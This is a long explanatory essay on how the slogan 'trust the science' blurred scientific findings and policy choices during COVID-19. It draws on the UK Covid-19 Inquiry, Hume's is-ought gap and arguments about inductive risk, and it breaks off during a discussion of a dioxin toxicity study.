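# "Trust the science": how a slogan merged scientific findings with policy choices

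## What the slogan means and how it was used in 2020

"Trust the science" and "follow the science" are political slogans that became common in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. People had made similar appeals before, most often about climate change. In 2020, ministers, health officials, journalists and campaigners used the slogans to defend lockdowns, school closures, mask rules and bans on large gatherings. Critics objected that these measures depended on more than science. Each measure placed burdens on some people, and an epidemiologist has no special authority on which burdens are justified.

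Much of the quarrel over "trust the science" comes from its ambiguity. It can mean believing well-supported findings, such as that the virus spreads through the air or that burning fossil fuels warms the planet (the belief reading). It can also mean adopting whatever policy scientists recommend, or whatever policy their findings supposedly require (the policy reading). Someone can accept the first reading and reject the second without contradiction, for example by accepting every number an epidemiologist produces and still thinking that schools should stay open. Because the slogan fits both readings, a minister could use it to give a decision the authority of well-tested findings, even though those findings alone did not determine the decision.

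### Facts and value judgments

A factual claim describes how the world is, was or will be, and evidence can help show whether it is true. "Closing schools will cut infections by a fifth" (an invented figure) is a factual claim, even if nobody yet knows whether it is right. A value judgment is about what is good, fair or more important, and evidence alone cannot settle it. "A fifth fewer infections is worth a term without lessons" is a value judgment about a trade-off, a choice in which getting more of one good means accepting less of another.

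The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, described in M. Anthony Mills's *Unmasking Scientific Expertise* (2021), shows how long a dispute about values can outlast a dispute about facts. In February of that year, two recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests indicated that it had spread to more than 200 others. President Gerald Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the entire country. By December, some 40 million Americans had been vaccinated, the press was widely reporting cases of a serious nerve disorder among them, and nobody outside the Fort Dix cluster had caught the virus. The government ended the programme. A *New York Times* opinion piece called it a fiasco. Many public health experts thought the government had been right to err on the side of caution with lives at stake, and a journal article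 was still defending that view in 2006. Both sides agree that the epidemic never came. They disagree about how much needless harm and expense a government should risk to guard against a catastrophe, and more blood tests cannot settle that question.

Most disputes are less clear-cut than this, and Mills himself thinks that disagreements about evidence and disagreements about values are often hard to separate in practice. They are still different, though, and calling both "the science" does not help people see which one they are having.

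### From the March for Science to the ministers' podium

Well before the pandemic, people were demanding that politicians heed scientists on climate change. Donald Trump called climate change a hoax in 2012. After he took office in January 2017, his administration froze research grants and restricted what scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency could say about their findings. On 22 April 2017 scientists and their supporters responded with the March for Science, held in Washington and more than 600 other cities. The organisers put worldwide attendance at 1.07 million.

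The marchers already combined the two readings. They wanted the government to accept the scientific consensus on climate change and evolution, which is a demand about belief, and they also wanted policy based on evidence. In a University of Delaware survey of 1,040 members of the march's Facebook groups, 97% called it very important to encourage officials to make policy from scientific facts and evidence. Only 45% said the same about becoming more involved in politics or policy-making themselves. Rush Holt, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science and supported the march, recognized the difficulty when he remarked that facts by themselves are "voiceless".

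In late February 2020 the British government adopted the phrase "follow the science." Ball (2021), in *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*, recalls ministers promising that their response would do so and repeating the phrase to the press like a mantra. At the televised briefings, a senior minister stood between the government's chief scientific advisers and announced the policy. The advisers presented the data, so viewers could easily conclude that the data had produced the policy.

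The advice came mainly from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which brings together experts from government, universities and industry to advise the UK government in a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. According to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on how ministers took their decisions, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. SAGE advises only on scientific matters and does not make policy. During the pandemic it did not assess the economic consequences of either the infection or the measures against it, and the government set up no equivalent body for economics. SAGE's advice therefore could not settle whether to impose a lockdown, because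 a large part of the trade-off was outside its remit.

Guesses about what ministers would tolerate also had some influence on the science that ministers said they were following. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller who advised the government, told the Inquiry that SAGE's modelling group had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March 2020. It was not clear to him that politicians would accept anything so radical.

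Hallett records that some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The public could do little to check the claim, since the government did not publish the minutes of SAGE's meetings until 29 May. Use of the phrase varied elsewhere in the United Kingdom. Arlene Foster, then First Minister of Northern Ireland, later described following the science as "something of a comfort blanket for society". The Welsh government usually described its decisions as "informed by" or "based on" science. In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon sometimes used the phrase, but on 23 April she also told the public that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgments.

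Around late summer, ministers in London began saying they were "listening to" the science rather than "following" it. By Ball's account, "following" had been dropped by the end of the year because nobody could believe it any longer. In September and October, scientists pressed for tougher measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government did not follow their advice. "Listening to" is the more honest phrase, because ministers can listen to scientists and then do something else, but the public still has to guess what they based that decision on.

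In the United States, the argument became part of the November 2020 presidential election. Trump and his administration often ignored or disparaged leading scientists, and Ball thinks the pandemic probably played a major part in his defeat by Joe Biden. Masks became a sign of party allegiance. But opinion did not always divide as the slogan would suggest. Mills cites a Kaiser Family Foundation poll from September 2020 in which over 60% of Americans worried that Trump was rushing the vaccines. That worry had more to do with Trump being president than with general opinions of science.

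### What the Irish newspapers made of it

The island of Ireland is a good place to see how far the press and public talked about science as ministers did, because its two governments faced the same virus and chose different rules. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (O'Connor, O'Connell et al., 2021) sorted by theme 952 articles from 11 newspapers and 603 tweets, all from the first five months of 2020 and all containing a word that began with "scien". It found widespread approval of basing policy on scientific evidence, and also a habit of speaking as if science itself made the decisions. One tweet, for example, regretted that science "says no" to mass gatherings in 2020. A model might estimate how many people would catch the virus at a gathering, but somebody has to decide whether that is too many.

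As the spring went on, some writers began to set science against economics. O'Connor and colleagues noticed that "science" in these articles had come to mean only preserving life, while "economics" covered prosperity and mental wellbeing. Epidemiologists can estimate deaths, but ranking the prevention of deaths above everything else is a value judgment, and the writers had made it part of what "science" meant. Nobody in the sample challenged the opposition between the two, but Ball does so on factual grounds, because the countries with the fewest deaths also tended to suffer the least economic damage.

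Ministers in Belfast and Dublin both claimed to follow the science, and when Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, spoke of the science "as it applies to Northern Ireland", a sceptical columnist asked whether chemistry was different across the border. The question was slightly unfair, because two governments can accept all the same findings and still choose differently if their hospitals or priorities differ, though neither can then claim that the findings determined its choice.

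The Irish study was designed to map what people were saying, so it did not measure how common each view was. Its keyword search missed any article that discussed the pandemic without mentioning science. Because the study looked at newspapers, it also does not show what their readers believed.

### The case for trusting scientific findings

The best defence of the slogan treats it as a claim about what to believe. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific findings deserve trust because scientists study the world continuously and work as a community in which trained people check one another, through peer review and the long scrutiny before tenure. This checking keeps any one person's prejudices from controlling the result, so her argument doesn't require scientists to be unusually wise or free of bias. When such a community converges on an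 answer, an outsider has good reason to accept it, much as a householder has good reason to accept what a licensed electrician says about the wiring. In 2004 Oreskes published a study of 928 peer-reviewed papers on climate change from the preceding decade, none of which disagreed with the consensus position.

Against that background, "trust the science" is a sensible thing to shout at a politician. An official who calls global warming a hoax has a fact wrong, which is different from weighing the costs of climate policy differently, and the remedy is to insist on the fact. The same goes for an official who tells the public that a dangerous virus is harmless. Lecturing either of them on the role of values in policy would miss the point.

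But the argument works best for older science, because checking takes time, and in the spring of 2020 the virus was only a few months old. By that summer, Ball notes, the World Health Organization had accepted only that airborne spread could not be ruled out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not acknowledge airborne transmission until October. There was no 928-paper consensus on questions like these. Critics of Oreskes add that other scientists have been unable to reproduce many peer-reviewed results.

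In her preface to the 2021 paperback, Oreskes wrote that COVID-19 had proved her argument by showing what happens when people distrust science and defy expert advice. She credited the success of Vietnam, South Korea and New Zealand to trusting science, by which she meant acting on public health recommendations that included lockdowns. But believing a finding is different from taking advice. The argument from consensus gives people a reason to believe what scientists have established about how a virus spreads, but no reason to think that scientists have also established how much schooling or income to give up to stop it.

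### Mills's charge

Mills accepts most of the case for believing scientists and calls their expertise indispensable. He objects to the policy reading of the slogan, which he calls a charade. Somebody has to interpret patchy evidence, weigh the risks and choose between conflicting goals, and talk of following the science hides those judgments.

Mills's main example is masks. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the best-known scientist in the US government, said that Americans should not be walking around in masks, and cited a lack of evidence that they worked. Within weeks the CDC was telling everyone to cover their faces outside the home. The usual explanation was that the science had progressed. In Ireland, the *Sunday Independent* told its readers in May that the science had "worked" and had changed minds about masks. Mills doubts this explanation, because people in Japan and China were already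 wearing masks and their governments had no evidence that others lacked. When he wrote, researchers had completed only one randomised trial of masks against the virus, in Denmark. It found no statistically significant protection for the wearer, but did not test whether masks protect other people. Fauci also said that masks were scarce and officials feared the public would hoard what health workers needed. Giving health workers priority was a reasonable policy choice, but the public mostly heard a claim about whether masks worked.

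Mills's example is not clear-cut. He concedes that new evidence also mattered, because a shortage is less likely if cloth masks work. He also infers, without showing it, that Asian governments weighed the trade-off differently. Ball explains similar advice in Britain differently. Jenny Harries, a deputy chief medical officer, had suggested that masks might do harm, but Ball could find no evidence for this. He thinks that advisers relied on intuition and sounded more certain than they should have. If he is right, part of the problem was poor factual advice, which more candour about values would not have fixed.

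Mills argues that people keep up this charade because it seems to suit everybody. Experts become indispensable, politicians can blame the experts when a policy is unpopular, and citizens can call their opponents irrational as well as wrong. He expects both experts and politicians to lose credibility eventually, though he offers little data for this.

### The Inquiry's finding

At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Alex Thomas, its expert witness on government decision-making, said that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their own part in unpalatable decisions. An *Irish Times* writer had used the same image in April 2020. Whitty called the idea that the government was following the science a misunderstanding, and potentially misleading, because ministers had also, and rightly, considered economic, social and political matters. Vallance thought that ministers had probably meant to show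 that they were paying attention to the evidence, but that the words blurred the difference between advice and policy. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, whose ministers repeated the phrase throughout the spring of 2020, testified that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had already shown him its limits, since only elected politicians could settle the moral dilemmas ahead.

Some witnesses defended the phrase. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, said it was simply true. Swann said scientists had advised and politicians had decided, so nobody had given scientists too much responsibility. That may well describe how decisions were made in Belfast, but the complaint was about what the public had heard.

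In November 2025 Hallett sided with the critics, finding that "following the science" had blurred the boundary between scientific advice and policy-making. She said ministers should not have used it as a mantra to justify their decisions, because implying that scientists had dictated the path obscured ministers' own accountability. Her language is milder than that of Whitty and the critics, who called the phrase misleading, but implying that scientists dictated decisions that ministers took is misleading by any ordinary standard. She added that the phrase might have contributed to the abuse that some members of the public directed at scientists. For future emergencies she prefers "informed by the science", though she concedes that even this leaves out the other considerations ministers have to balance.

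## How a finding becomes a recommendation

People often move from scientific advice to policy without noticing. The philosopher David Hume complained about a similar habit in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. The moral writers he read would begin with statements about what is the case, then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. They never explained how they deduced the second kind of statement from the first, and Hume found such a deduction "altogether inconceivable".

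Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, traces the complaint to a rule that logicians of Hume's day took for granted: the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that was not already in the premises. If "ought" appears only in the conclusion, the argument is missing a premise. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out a technical exception. From "masks cut infections" it follows that either masks cut infections or everybody ought to wear one. But the argument would be just as valid if it ended "or everybody ought to wear a top hat", so it cannot justify a mask policy.

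Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets out several readings, and on some of them his point was much narrower than what philosophers now call Hume's Law, the principle that no set of purely factual premises yields a conclusion about values. For policy, the principle matters more than whether Hume held it. The principle doesn't make values arbitrary. Some philosophers have used it to argue that moral judgments only express feelings, but Pigden thinks this is a mistake, because the gap between facts and values is a matter of ordinary logic. Nobody can deduce a conclusion about trousers from premises that never mention them either, and claims about trousers aren't matters of opinion as a result.

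### The missing premise

Here is a pandemic argument as people usually made it:

1. Wearing masks indoors reduces the spread of a dangerous virus.
2. Therefore, the government should require people to wear masks indoors.

The first line is a factual claim and the second is a recommendation. To get from one to the other, the argument needs something like this:

- The government should require people to accept a small burden when this prevents serious illness and death in others.

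This is a bridge premise, the value statement that somebody must add to a factual claim before a recommendation follows. It is easy to leave out because many people would accept it. Strictly, the argument also needs a premise that masks are a small burden.

A Harvard epidemiologist accused the US Food and Drug Administration of killing people by "not following the science" when it blocked rapid home tests for COVID-19. In *There's No Such Thing as "Following the Science"*, Chappell (2021) agreed that the agency had been too cautious, but he called its failure an ethical one. A regulator could know everything about a test and still give too little weight to the people who will fall ill while it waits for a better one.

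Sometimes a single word contains a bridge premise. The word "safe" does this in "The vaccine is safe," even though the sentence looks like a plain factual claim. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives the hypothetical example of a vaccine that has harmful side effects in 0.1% of the people who take it. If every American took it, about 330,000 people would suffer those effects. A large enough trial can estimate the rate of side effects, but whether such a vaccine counts as safe depends on how much harm is acceptable for the sake of the benefit.

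### A hypothetical school closure

Numbers make it easier to see what a bridge premise does. The following example is hypothetical, and so are all its figures.

A district has 10,000 pupils and is deciding whether to close its schools for 8 weeks. Closing would cost 80,000 pupil-weeks of schooling and avert some number of deaths, D. To compare the two, somebody has to decide how many pupil-weeks one averted death is worth. Call that number λ (the Greek letter lambda). The district should close its schools only if

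λD > 80,000

or, dividing both sides by D, only if λ is greater than 80,000/D. The table gives this threshold for three values of D.

| Deaths averted (D) | Threshold for λ, in pupil-weeks per death | Pupils missing all 8 weeks, per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

D is a factual matter. It may be very hard to estimate, but epidemiologists know what sort of evidence would help. λ expresses the bridge premise as a number, and no one can find it by studying the virus.

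Suppose two members of the district's school board both put λ at 25,000, but one believes closing would avert 2 deaths and the other believes it would avert 5. The first calculates a benefit of 50,000 pupil-weeks, which is less than 80,000, and wants to stay open. The second calculates 125,000 and wants to close. Better evidence about D would settle their disagreement. Two other members agree that D is 4, but one puts λ at 30,000 and the other at 10,000. The first calculates 120,000 and wants to close, while the second calculates 40,000 and wants to stay open. More studies confirming that D is 4 would not bring them closer to agreement.

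New evidence about D could still lead the two members to vote the same way on the schools. Both would vote to close them if D turned out to be 10, and to keep them open if it turned out to be 2. They would vote differently only if D were between about 2.7 and 8. Evidence can therefore settle the decision even if the members still disagree about what a death averted is worth.

Some people will object to λ because they think nobody should put a numerical value on a life. The philosopher John Dupré, in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Following the science in the COVID-19 pandemic*, accepts that people may find this unbearably distasteful, but says that they must then give up economic evaluation of pandemic policy. Giving it up does not remove the trade-off. A board that keeps its schools open while believing that D is 4 has acted as if λ were no more than 20,000, even if no one stated a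 number. It could avoid the calculation by following a rule, for example that the state must never sacrifice children's education to protect adults, but that rule is also a value judgment.

Saying that a life is worth any amount of schooling doesn't help either, because schools would then have to close whenever closing averted any deaths. John Jenkins, president of the University of Notre Dame, made this point when he decided to reopen his campus. According to the Cato essay, he reasoned that if health had absolute priority, he would have to keep everyone away until a vaccine was universally available, and that science could not determine how to weigh health against the loss of education and research.

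Researchers have tried to measure the trade-offs that people would accept. For *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (2020), Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter asked about 1,000 Dutch adults on 22 April 2020 to choose repeatedly between two ways out of lockdown, each described only by its effects, such as deaths, lasting injuries, lost income and children left behind at school. From these choices the researchers inferred that the average respondent would accept lasting educational disadvantage for 18 children to avoid one death. The estimates differed widely when they sorted respondents into three groups. The figure was roughly 61 children for the largest group, about half the sample, and about 12 for a second group, which had more highly educated people in it. The remaining fifth, among whom older people were over-represented, gave no statistically significant weight to deaths. In Portugal, *Trade-offs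 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) used the same method and found that people put much more weight on avoiding deaths than on the other effects.

The district can't use these figures in its sum, because they concern lasting disadvantage and the sum counts missed weeks. More fundamentally, a survey can establish what people think averting a death is worth, which is a fact about those people. Whether a government should act on their average answer is a further value judgment, which, as Hume argued, doesn't follow from facts alone.

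### Uncertainty and unequal costs

No government in 2020 knew its D. Oxman, Selstø and colleagues (2025), in *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, note that modelling studies disagreed about whether closing schools reduced community transmission. Researchers had registered 3,571 trials of COVID-19 drugs by April 2022, but only 35 trials of non-drug measures. The estimates may also reflect values. Modellers sometimes have to guess, and *Should science lead*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that their guesses may reflect which error they think would be worse.

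Suppose the district has two equally credible models, one giving D = 2 and the other D = 10. A board member who puts λ at 10,000 and uses the average, D = 6, gets 60,000 and votes to stay open. A colleague with the same λ thinks one should prepare for the worse case in an emergency, so she uses D = 10, gets 100,000 and votes to close. They agree about the evidence and the value of averting a death, but vote differently because they have different attitudes to risk. Oxman and colleagues make a related point about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should take proportionate precautions against serious threats before the evidence is complete. Applying it means judging how credible and serious a threat is, and they think such judgments need democratic as well as expert input.

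The district can also calculate how much it would gain from resolving the uncertainty. With λ at 20,000 and D averaging 6, the board closes schools. If D is really 2, it has given up 80,000 pupil-weeks for a benefit it values at 40,000, a net loss of 40,000. The chance of that loss is one in two, so finding out first which model is right would be worth 20,000 pupil-weeks on average, provided that no one died because of the delay.

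The total of 80,000 does not show who loses the weeks. If 2,000 of the pupils have no computer and nowhere quiet to work, the board might decide to count each week they lose as three. Their 16,000 weeks would become 48,000, the total would rise to 112,000, and the threshold at D = 4 would rise from 20,000 to 28,000. The weight of three is the board's judgment, unlike the number of pupils without a computer, which the district can find out by asking them. And if most of the people saved are old, as they would be with this virus, the board also has to decide how much it may fairly take from one group to protect another, which a single total does not show.

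### The Omicron comparison

If values matter this much, governments with the same evidence should sometimes choose differently. In *We can't just follow the science*, published on the BMJ's medical ethics blog in December 2021, Franklin Miller argues that they did. Anthony Fauci had just told *The Atlantic* that the basis of the Biden administration's pandemic policy was "all science". As the Omicron variant spread rapidly, several Western European countries were bringing back lockdowns of varying strictness and requiring vaccine passports for restaurants and public gatherings, but the Biden administration decided against such measures. Since the governments had the same scientific evidence, Miller says, science alone could not have determined their policies.

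The conclusion is right, but the comparison supports it less than Miller suggests, because a difference in policy doesn't prove a difference in values. As with Belfast and Dublin, local facts may have differed as well as priorities. Miller himself reports that the administration thought the measures unnecessary partly because vaccines and boosters were readily available. In the example, two districts that both put λ at 20,000 will choose differently if closing averts 2 deaths in one and 10 in the other.

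Miller's better example is mask and vaccine mandates. He favours them because he thinks people should not be free to expose others to avoidable risks of disease and death, and he says Americans on the political right see them as an unjust restriction on freedom. Two people with these views could live on the same street, with the same hospital and infection rate, and still disagree about the mandates.

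### How hidden values disguise a dispute

The philosopher Erik Angner gives an example from Sweden, where the Royal Academy of Sciences convened an expert group on COVID-19 in September 2020. The group's eight members were all professors of medicine or biomedical science, and the academy told them to keep a "scientific focus" and leave economic consequences aside. In November 2021 the group reported that Sweden should have promptly made masks compulsory in all indoor settings outside the home. It also described lockdown as a "success factor".

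Angner objects that the group drew conclusions about what Sweden should have done, although its brief covered only the facts. He takes no side on masks and doesn't suspect anyone of deception. He thinks the members probably believed the science had settled the matter. But he argues that when experts don't state their values, a disagreement over values looks like a disagreement about science, and the decision goes to people who have no special expertise in making it.

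A slogan that mentions only the science gives people who dislike a policy a reason to attack the science. If the school board member who puts λ at 30,000 announces that "the science says close", the member who puts it at 10,000 has no obvious way to reply except by disputing the science, and she might go looking for a study in which D is 2. Chappell makes a similar observation about opponents of a policy who attack the underlying research to create confusion. Neither he nor Angner measures how often this happens, and some people would reject a finding however carefully anyone presented it.

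Angner also thinks the expert group would have had a stronger case for masks if it had talked about values. The burden of masks is small and fairly even, though it is heavier for people who are hard of hearing. Lockdown is a large burden that falls very unevenly. Someone with a garden and a wine cellar may hardly mind it, while others are stuck in cramped flats, cannot afford to miss work or live with a violent partner. Spelling out the values therefore makes the case for lockdown harder to accept.

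Experts can confuse the public when they don't explain the values behind their advice, as a US example shows. According to the Cato essay, 1,300 public health officials signed a letter at the end of May 2020 supporting the protests over George Floyd's murder, after condemning earlier protests against business closures. A person can consistently believe that two gatherings are equally risky and that only one is worth the risk. But anyone who had thought the risk alone ruled out protests would conclude that either the science had changed or the experts had never been following it.

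In Britain, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises ministers on vaccines, was more open about what it had left out. In September 2021 it considered whether to recommend vaccinating healthy 12 to 15-year-olds. According to a UK government press release, it found that the health benefits were marginally greater than the known harms, but that the margin was too small to support vaccinating everyone in that age group. Calling the margin too small is a value judgment, though one within the committee's remit. The effects on education were outside that remit, so the committee suggested that ministers consult the four chief medical officers, who then recommended offering a first dose. Readers of the JCVI's statement could see that the two bodies might reach different recommendations without disagreeing about the vaccine. Many people evidently had not read it, since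 a witness later complained to a UK Parliament committee that some commentators had overlooked the JCVI's finding that vaccinated children were at slightly lower risk.

### When "the science says" is harmless

One sensible objection is that when nearly everyone shares the bridge premise, "the science says act" is just a shorter way of giving the whole argument. Angner points out that a forecast of rain doesn't by itself establish that anyone should carry an umbrella, because that also depends on wanting to stay dry. But nearly everyone does want to stay dry, so people don't need to state that premise every time they mention the weather.

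In some cases that is true. Suppose that closing the district's schools for six weeks would avert exactly as many deaths as closing them for eight. Six weeks is then the better choice for anyone who values schooling at all, whatever their λ. Or suppose that closing one school of 100 pupils for a single week would avert 4 deaths. The threshold is then 25 pupil-weeks per death, and it is hard to imagine a board member with a lower λ. Conversely, if closing the whole district had a one in a hundred chance of averting one death, λ would have to be above 8 million to justify it. The shorthand is harmless in these cases because the decision would be the same for any credible estimate of D and any λ that people are likely to hold.

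The Cato essay similarly says that science leads easily to a decision when an effect is large and abrupt and nothing else important is at stake. If a drug's side effects rise sharply above a certain dose, and a slightly lower dose works almost as well, doctors don't need moral philosophy to choose the lower dose.

Pandemic rules seldom met that standard. Masks came closer than most, but the shorthand covered two different steps. Moving from "masks work" to "it would be wise to wear one" takes a premise that most people accept, while concluding that "the state may punish you for not wearing one" takes a premise about freedom, which the Americans Miller describes disagreed about. Lockdowns and school closures were even further from the standard because their burdens were large and fell unevenly.

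A premise can also lose support while the slogan stays the same. Chorus and colleagues write that when lockdown began in the Netherlands, most people agreed that the country should do everything it could to protect hospitals and save lives. About six weeks later, with pressure on hospitals easing, the public was arguing about how to weigh those aims against schooling and income. "The science says stay closed" might have passed as shorthand in March, but by late April anyone who said it was taking one side in that argument.

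A reader commenting on Chappell's post defended the phrase as being about what to believe, a criticism of people whose policies rest on claims that contradict the expert consensus. Chappell worried that even with this meaning, the phrase would encourage the idea that policy follows from science alone.

Stating the premise usually takes only a sentence, and some doctors already have a procedure for it. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a guide for people who turn medical evidence into recommendations, tells them to make clear the values and preferences behind each one. The school board could do the same by announcing that it was closing because it expected to prevent four deaths and thought this worth the loss of 80,000 pupil-weeks of schooling. Parents who disagreed could then say whether they doubted the estimate of four deaths or thought that preventing them didn't justify the lost schooling.

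## Value judgments inside scientific work

When the school board announces that it expects to prevent four deaths and thinks this worth 80,000 pupil-weeks, it combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. Somebody had to decide that the evidence was good enough to say "four", and if that decision also depends on values, the estimate and the value judgment are harder to separate than they look.

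The value-free ideal is the view that social, moral and political values should not influence how scientists assess evidence. According to the philosopher Heather Douglas in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), its supporters accept that values help decide which questions scientists study, how they may treat human subjects and what society does with the results. They also let scientists prefer theories for reasons related to knowledge itself, such as reliability. But they want to keep all other values out when scientists choose methods and record and interpret data.

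### Rudner's argument

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"). He wanted to show that even a scientist with no prejudices would have to make value judgments. Others had already pointed out that choosing a research problem involves values and that scientists have prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a defender of the ideal can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science starts and that prejudice is a fault good scientists try to overcome.

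Rudner argues that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. We would demand much more evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because being wrong about the drug could kill people.

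Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis carries a risk of error, and how much risk is acceptable depends on how bad each error would be. Statisticians deal with this whenever they choose a significance level, the standard a result must meet before they count it as more than chance. At the usual 5% level, researchers who test a chemical that does nothing will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but causes researchers to miss more real effects. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's comment that there is "nothing sacred" about the three levels in common use.

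### How sure is sure enough

A little algebra makes Rudner's point exact. Suppose the hypothesis is that a chemical is dangerous, and its probability given the evidence is p. A scientist can err by accepting the hypothesis when the chemical is harmless (a false positive) or rejecting it when the chemical is dangerous (a false negative). Let c_FP and c_FN measure how much worse each error is than getting the answer right.

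Accepting the hypothesis is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Accepting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a danger is nine times worse than a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either. In Rudner's drug test the hypothesis is that the drug is safe, so the deadly mistake is accepting it when it is false. If that is 99 times worse than throwing away a good batch, the threshold rises to 0.99.

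Suppose two toxicologists agree that the probability that a chemical is dangerous is 0.3. One thinks a false alarm would be as bad as a missed danger, and tells the public there isn't enough evidence that the chemical is dangerous. The other thinks a missed danger would be nine times worse, and tells the public that it is dangerous. They have read the same studies and agree about every number, but listeners would think they disagreed about the science.

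Institutions also differ in which errors they try hardest to avoid. Douglas points out that emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse, while courts would rather let some guilty people go than convict the innocent. Scientific disciplines can differ too. In *A Veneer of Objectivity*, a 2021 forum on the pandemic in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh observed that evidence-based medicine and public health epidemiology sometimes use different standards of evidence. That may explain part of the disagreement over masks. Doctors are used to demanding randomised trials before they prescribe a drug, because drugs can do serious harm. But if wearing a useless mask is only a ninth as bad as going without a useful one, a 10% chance that masks work is enough to justify wearing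 them.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. He thought they should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act on it.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. Wrongly accepting that the batch is clean would be worse if a doctor plans to give it to children than if a vet plans to give it to pet monkeys, and the laboratory can't tell from the hypothesis which use is planned. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the doctor needs to be 99.9% sure and the vet 90% sure, and that the laboratory puts the probability that the batch is clean at 98%. If the laboratory announces that the batch is clean, it endangers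 children. If it applies the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If it reports 98%, the vet can use the batch and the doctor can refuse it. People may use a law of nature in countless different decisions, so Jeffrey thinks it is meaningless to ask how bad it would be to accept one mistakenly.

This arrangement is appealing for policy because scientists supply the probability p and elected politicians decide how bad each kind of error would be. But Jeffrey acknowledged problems with it. Physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them. More seriously, many statisticians of his day thought that often nobody has reasonable grounds for assigning a probability. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.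 If there were no test results for the chemical, the rule would have everyone treat it as dangerous whenever missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, even if the chance of danger were one in a million. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible in some situations, and he admitted that nobody had a good account of which ones. Deciding to use the rule therefore involves a judgment about risk that the evidence does not settle.

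Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's main proposal. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He could only reply that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, which leaves it unclear what they could report. Douglas later renewed the objection, arguing that estimating the uncertainty pushes the value judgment back a level, where it is harder to see.

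That is right in principle, but how much it matters in practice varies widely. A regulator might, for example, restrict a chemical if its probability of being dangerous exceeds 0.1. If scientists report 0.6 and the true figure might be as low as 0.4, she restricts it either way, so their decision that the estimate was good enough doesn't affect the outcome. If they report 0.12 and the true figure might be 0.05, that decision could determine whether she restricts it.

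Advisers usually can't report their full uncertainty. An official who has to sort risks into "low", "medium" and "high" must decide where one category ends and the next begins, and that decision may determine whether anybody acts. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. She thinks they have to make value judgments for fundamental practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

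### Rat livers and the earlier stages of research

Jeffrey's proposal assumes that a scientist finishes a study with sound data and only has to decide what to report. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers face inductive risk much earlier, when they choose methods, record data and interpret them. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Regulators relied on it heavily. The researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and then examined the animals for tumours.

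Pathologists have assessed the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Kociba's team reported the original count. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency produced another in 1980, and a panel of seven, assembled at the paper industry's request, produced a third in 1990. The seven could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and described agreement by four of them as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

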